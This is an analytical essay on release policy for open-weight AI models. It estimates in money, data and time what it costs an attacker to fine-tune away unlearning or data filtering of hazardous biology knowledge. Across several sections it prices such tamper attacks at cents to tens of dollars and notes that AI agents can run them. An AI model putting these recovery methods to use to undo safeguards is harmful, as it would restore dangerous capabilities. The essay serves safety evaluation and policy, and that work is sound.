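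The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It may then relax its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

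The last of those conditions is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It works well between companies that host their models, because each has filters and monitoring that the other can try to exceed. But if a rival publishes weights with no protection, almost any safeguard is stronger. Most of the restraint would then have to come from the condition about overall risk, which is a question of marginal risk.

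Written rules also help only if outsiders can see companies applying them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to publish one.

### Whether each release lowers the bar

A common worry about relative standards is that they loosen over time, because each new model only has to be no worse than what is already available, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

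Taken literally, the alternative-source standard doesn't have this problem. After a release, the cheapest source of the knowledge is either the old one or the new model, so the new bar is

$$O_a^{\text{new}} = \min\big(O_a,\ C_a(\theta)\big).$$

If the model passed, $C_a(\theta)$ is at least $O_a$, and the bar stays where it was. The bar can ratchet down only if the standard allows some tolerance, as in OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss didn't "substantially" advance the frontier. Suppose the bar is $5,000 and developers accept models that undercut the current bar by up to 10%. If every release undercuts it by the full 10%, the bar falls to about $1,740 after ten releases and $610 after twenty.

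Developers have to allow some tolerance because they can't measure small differences. Some of the tests on gpt-oss had margins of error several percentage points wide. A true advance of two points would usually go unnoticed, and the next advance might too.

Fixing the reference stops the drift. If every developer compares with what was available on a certain date, twenty releases can together undercut the original bar by 10% rather than 88%. The EU code seems to work roughly this way. If a developer skips part of the risk assessment because its model resembles a reference model, the new model hasn't completed the assessment, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next one. The drawback of a fixed date is that the comparison gradually becomes outdated, so a developer may end up withholding something that everyone can already get.

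### The least careful developer

Since $O_a$ is the cost of the cheapest source, a single careless release can lower it for every developer. If one company publishes a model that freely explains the specialised technique, the cost drops from $5,000 to roughly nothing. Every other developer's unlearned model then passes, even if ten training steps would undo the unlearning. Özcan and colleagues describe this situation, in which one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

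A supporter of the standard can reply that this is true. Once the knowledge is freely available, hiding it in one more model protects nobody, so the standard should reflect that.

The reply is sound for a single decision about a single piece of knowledge, but the standard also affects how developers behave. If every company may publish whatever another has already published, each has a reason to wait for another to go first and less reason to spend money on unlearning. In their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison a "moving target" and object that the company made it without outside oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They want a shared standard for releases, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

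The comparison also depends on what the careless developer released. If its model is so large that few people can run it, a small model with the same knowledge makes that knowledge available to more people. The cost of the other source therefore has to include the computers needed to use it.

### Facts and explanations

A language model can pick out the facts relevant to an attacker's task, explain them and answer questions when something goes wrong. Comparisons with textbooks and search engines overlook this help because they assume that the attacker gets the same thing from each source, even though the facts in a library are scattered. Releasing a model may therefore give attackers new help even if all the facts are already on the internet.

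Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not give people significantly more access to information for a biological attack than the internet did. They also suggest that information may not be the main barrier. The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides, because people with models got further through the steps, as one would expect if explanations help, but didn't finish more often.

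An evaluator should define the target by what a person can do with the source. For example, they could measure the resources needed to get a beginner through a certain protocol, including the beginner's time, rather than the resources needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. This is much harder to measure, and the trial showed that it can take many people.

An attacker can also get explanations from the other sources by combining them. Filtered models could still make good use of a hazardous abstract in their prompt, so someone could give a textbook to any capable open-weight model and ask it questions. The fair comparison for a relearned model is therefore often another model together with the library. If that combination works well, the specialised technique no longer costs $5,000 to get elsewhere, and the unlearned model might pass after all. But the unlearned model might work just as well with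 the library, without any relearning. Its release would then add little only because other capable models were already available.

### Sources that can disappear

Some other sources of the knowledge are temporary. A company can fix or withdraw a hosted model, a website can take down a page, and a government can restrict who may teach a technique. By contrast, Casper and colleagues point out that if a hosting site stops distributing published weights, this only makes them harder to find.

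Suppose recovering the knowledge from an unlearned model costs $50, and the model passes the relative standard because a hosted chatbot gives the same help for $20. A month later the chatbot's owner stops it from giving that help, and the cheapest alternative to the unlearned model costs $5,000. The unlearned model is now the cheapest source by far, and its developer can't take it back.

A cautious developer would therefore count only sources about as permanent as the release, such as printed books, widely copied papers and other published weights. By this rule, comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 supports a claim about marginal risk, but comparing it with o3 doesn't, because OpenAI can change or withdraw o3.

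### How long a comparison lasts

The cost of other sources can also fall quickly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a hosted model had just become able to teach the specialised technique, and the lag were about a year, a free, downloadable model would be able to teach it a year from now. An unlearned model with a recovery cost of $200 would then fail the standard today and pass in twelve months without having changed.

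These are estimates of general ability, and hazardous knowledge could take longer to spread if the developers of open-weight models filtered it out. The gap they describe also keeps changing. During the gpt-oss study, two of the three rival open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests didn't include them.

A verdict under this standard should therefore state its date and the sources considered. A developer whose model fails by a wide margin today could wait until the knowledge is available elsewhere, and even a year's delay may be useful if it gives others time to prepare. But a developer who has already released a model because it passed can't count on the verdict lasting. The cost of recovery falls as training gets cheaper, and it may fall faster than the cost of a book or an expert.

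## What a recovery cost amounts to in money, data and time

A model can far exceed the never-trained standard and still be very cheap to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on web pages after filtering out the most medical fifth of the text. For some models, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical pages. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. At a billion weights, the model with the extra steps needed about 20 times as much text as the one trained with the filter alone, which serves as the never-trained standard.

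That was still only 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of a few hundred scientific papers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so the attack needs

$$6 \times (1.03\times10^{9}) \times (2.09\times10^{6}) \approx 1.3\times10^{16}$$

operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does about $1.2\times10^{18}$ an hour at 34% of its top speed, which is the efficiency that Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume. The attack would therefore take about 40 seconds. At $4.50 an hour, the cloud company Nebius's price from October 2026 according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, it would cost about 5 cents.

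A short run wastes some of the chip's time, but even at ten times the cost, the bill would be only 50 cents. A model can also predict papers well without having recovered everything. After Glarou and Jaggi ran the attack about eight times as long, which would cost only about 40 cents, the unlearned model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. The ratio is high because teaching the filtered model cost only about a quarter of a cent.

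### Pricing the Deep Ignorance attack

O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models that look much harder to attack, since the attack on them lasted about 10,000 steps. They report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is 34 chip-hours if that was the time for one run. Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours as the total for all four runs, and estimate about 10 chip-hours for a run that changes every weight.

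In July 2026, *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), a page by Hyperbolic, which rents out chips, listed H200 prices from $3.49 to $6.87 an hour. Nebius's price from October is $5.40 an hour.

| Length of one run | At $3.49 | At $5.40 | At $6.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 chip-hours | $119 | $184 | $234 |
| 10 chip-hours | $35 | $54 | $69 |

The first row fits a cost of about $200 and the second a cost of about $50. The second is probably closer to the actual cost, since training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations, or 10 to 11 chip-hours at the same 34% efficiency (an H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed).

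At $54 for 10,000 steps, each step costs about half a cent. In the earlier example, recovery took 60 steps on an unlearned model and 600 on a never-trained one. If those steps cost the same, recovery costs about 30 cents on the unlearned model and $3 on the never-trained one. The unlearned model falls far short of the never-trained standard, but meeting that standard would add only about $2.70 to an attacker's cost.

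O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so the $54 their attack cost may not be enough for full recovery. Continuing wouldn't cost much more, though. They point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run more.

Specialised biology models are also cheap to retrain. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, attacked a 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2, a DNA-sequence model whose developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. After 50 training steps, which took 0.72 H100-hours, the model predicted the sequences of a virus species it had never seen about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. Improving its predictions of the effects of mutations took 28.9 H100-hours. This raised their correlation with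 laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, which closed much of the gap to models trained without such a filter. At $4.50 per H100-hour, the two attacks cost about $3 and $130.

Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with and without viral proteins, so they could compare the two properly. Bringing their largest filtered model, with 3 billion weights, up to the unfiltered model's level on viral proteins took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or less than $80 at $4 an hour. Pretraining that model would cost about $19,000 by the six-operations rule, so an attacker can recover the filtered knowledge for less than half a percent of the pretraining cost.

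### What the attacker has to pay for besides computing

A fuller estimate of the recovery cost is

$$C = E + D + nc,$$

where $E$ is the cost of the expertise to run the attack, $D$ the cost of the data, $n$ the number of training steps and $c$ the price of the computing for one step. Most tests of unlearning measure only $n$.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that $D$ is the real obstacle. They trained on WMDP's biology forget set, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and evaluations. From this they infer that good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They add that truly dangerous material may be much harder to assemble than a harmless substitute, but that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to the attack's success.

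The $200,000 figure is a weak guide to what an attacker would pay. It includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and covers cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The biology documents are scientific texts, and much of the science is already published. Data for DNA and protein models are mostly free. Wei and colleagues took their data from a public repository with over 10 million virus sequences from human hosts. If one person assembles a good dataset and shares it, $D$ falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

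Data can still be a barrier if the attacker can't get any that is close enough to the target. When Wei and colleagues held out a whole genus (a group of related species) of herpesviruses and trained on the rest of the family for 2,000 steps, performance on the missing genus didn't improve significantly. The protein models' performance in predicting a viral family also depended on having data from that family. Maiwald and colleagues therefore think controlling access to such data could help where filtering alone doesn't.

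Including $D$ can change the comparison between an unlearned and a never-trained model. Suppose the data cost $10,000, and recovery takes 60 steps on the unlearned model and 600 on the never-trained one. The totals are $10,000.30 and $10,003, so the ratio of costs is almost 1 even though the ratio of steps is 0.1. A developer who reported only the total cost would hide that unlearning had mostly failed.

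But the unlearned model might not need the $10,000 data. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, free, unrelated Wikipedia articles were enough to undo circuit breaking but not filtering. If harmless text brings back the knowledge in 60 steps, the comparison is 30 cents against $10,003. Removal may improve on suppression mainly by forcing the attacker to find data, rather than by adding a few hundred training steps.

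### When AI systems do the work

Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may currently be unable to fine-tune a language model. This barrier is weakening, because a coding agent can write and run the training program for someone who couldn't do it alone. $E$ then falls to the price of using the agent for every open-weight model at once, including those already released.

AI systems can also prepare the data. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the whole biology forget set to test whether misinformation would make a model harder to teach. An attacker could have papers rewritten accurately instead. Zhao and colleagues found that models learn facts far better from questions and answers than from articles, so rewriting papers in that format might reduce both the amount of text and the number of steps an attack needs.

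An attacker still needs the papers in order to rewrite them. A model that could write the hazardous material without them would already be another source of the knowledge, so retraining a second model on its output would mainly give the attacker a private copy.

Unexpectedly, fine-tuning on the false documents also often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. An attacker might therefore reach a target score with text that teaches nothing true, for less money than it would take to recover the ability itself. The dollar figures for language models thus look too low as estimates of what real help with a weapon would cost. Maiwald and colleagues likewise warn that their measures show skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

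### A ceiling that falls every year

Recovery never has to cost more than training from scratch, and training from scratch keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, and that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. Together, these estimates imply that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

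If costs fall by a factor $g$ each year, a barrier that must still be worth $B$ after $T$ years has to start at

$$C_0 = B\,g^{T}.$$

The table shows what it takes to keep the cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years.

| What improves | Yearly factor | Factor over three years | Cost needed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4 | 2.7 | $27,000 |
| Methods only | 3 | 27 | $270,000 |
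| Both | 4.2 | 74 | $740,000 |

These figures are far above $54. No safeguard on a model like those of O'Brien and colleagues could reach the last two, because an attacker facing a $740,000 recovery cost would train a new model instead. Each of their models took about 15,600 H100-hours to train, which costs about $70,000 at $4.50 an hour. After three years at the fastest rate, training one would cost less than $1,000.

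A larger model would stay expensive to train for longer. If costs fall at the fastest rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years and less than $10,000 after five. If only hardware improves, the cost would take nearly 14 years to fall below $100,000.

The fastest rate, Epoch's threefold figure, applies better to the ceiling than to the attack itself because it comes from training new models, where developers can change the architecture, the data and everything else. An attacker who fine-tunes an existing model must keep most of its design and may gain much less from such progress. But a new attack can suddenly lower the cost of recovery, as Qi and colleagues showed with RepNoise and TAR.

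The hardware trend is also doubtful in the short run. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, people in the industry expected before late 2025 that rents for the H100 and H200 would drop considerably as newer chips arrived, but demand held firm or grew. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the median price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The comparison is rough because the list of providers changed.

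The rise in 2026 was much steeper for some chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 since January. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% and 54%. Either way, the same attack on the same chip cost more in October than in January.

This offers little protection, because a shortage can end and an attacker may already own a chip. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so the price of a calculation may have risen less than the price of an hour of chip time. But the figures show that 1.4 isn't a guaranteed minimum rate of decline. If hardware prices stayed flat and methods kept improving, the starting cost would be the $270,000 in the middle row.

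### Whether larger models are harder to retrain

The best hope for a higher barrier is that large models cost much more to retrain than small ones. Suppose the cost grows as a power $k$ of the number of weights $N$:

$$C(N) = C(N_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}.$$

Suppose recovery costs $54 for a model with 7 billion weights and grows as the $k$th power of the number of weights. For a model with 700 billion weights, the cost would reach $27,000 if $k$ were about 1.35 and $740,000 if $k$ were about 2.1. For a model with 70 billion weights, reaching those costs would require a $k$ of about 2.7 and 4.1, respectively.

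The available measurements are mostly lower. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the computing needed for recovery rose by a factor of 32 to 83, which implies a $k$ of 1.2 to 1.5. Between their two largest models, $k$ was only 0.7 to 1.2. The ranges are wide because they trained one model of each size and tested recovery only every few hundred steps.

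In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo filtering stayed about the same or fell slightly as the number of weights grew ninefold. The cost still rose, with a $k$ of about 0.9, because each token takes more computing in a larger model. With their extra training steps, $k$ was about 1.8. That faster growth is encouraging, but the cost starts very low. Extending the trend from 5 cents at a billion weights to 700 billion weights gives less than $5,000, and an extrapolation over so large a range is not very reliable.

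Researchers also disagree on whether recovery takes a larger or smaller share of pretraining as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of training text, which may partly explain the difference. The evidence doesn't rule out a useful barrier to recovery in very large models, but no one has measured one.

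### Who gains time

Since no barrier lasts, people often defend safeguards on the ground that they buy time for other defences, such as better screening by companies that make DNA to order. How much time depends on the attacker's budget. If breaking a safeguard costs $C_0$ today, it holds off someone with a budget of $B$ for

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. For a safeguard that costs $740,000 to break, this gives the following.

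| Attacker's budget | Costs fall 4.2 times a year | Costs fall 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 years | 13 years |
| $100,000 | 1.4 years | 6 years |
| $1 million | None | None |

Even a very strong safeguard therefore gives no protection against the attacker Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss, who has millions of dollars for computing. A cost of $10,000 is also unlikely to deter people who could pay for a laboratory and the work of producing a virus. The delay mostly affects people with little money, and only until someone shares a retrained copy or publishes an unprotected model of similar ability.

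Almost anyone can afford $54 of computing, so that cost doesn't delay recovery. Filtering still hinders people who would never fine-tune a model or don't know where to find a retrained copy, and it makes others look for data. How long that search delays them is much harder to calculate. $D$ may stay high for a decade or disappear the day someone uploads a dataset, rather than shrinking by a steady percentage each year.

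The argument also depends on somebody using the time. A three-year delay is very useful if DNA companies introduce better screening before it ends, but of little use otherwise. A developer who knows that a particular defence will be ready in a year could also wait until then to publish the weights, which doesn't rely on the safeguard holding.

### Reporting a ratio with its price

*TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the evaluation of tamper resistance, in which papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures. A ratio alone doesn't show these choices. Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can even change which of two models seems easier to teach, so a ratio needs a description of the attack used for each side of the ratio.

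Anyone deciding on release also needs to know the price of the cheapest known attack, along with the date and hourly rate used to calculate it, since H200 rental prices more than doubled within a year. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for worst-case tests to include methods other than fine-tuning, such as merging models or editing weights directly. A price based on fine-tuning alone may therefore be too high. The report should identify the data the attacker used and whether they are public, because $D$ is set to zero if a test supplies a finished dataset. The developer has to specify which attackers the safeguard should stop, how much they can spend and how long the safeguard must hold.

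Recovery on Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took 20 times as much fine-tuning as on a filtered model. It used 2.09 million tokens of freely available medical papers and about 5 cents of computing at October 2026 prices. The ratio is evidence that their training method works, but recovery needed so little data and money that, at this size, the method wouldn't stop anyone who wanted the knowledge back.
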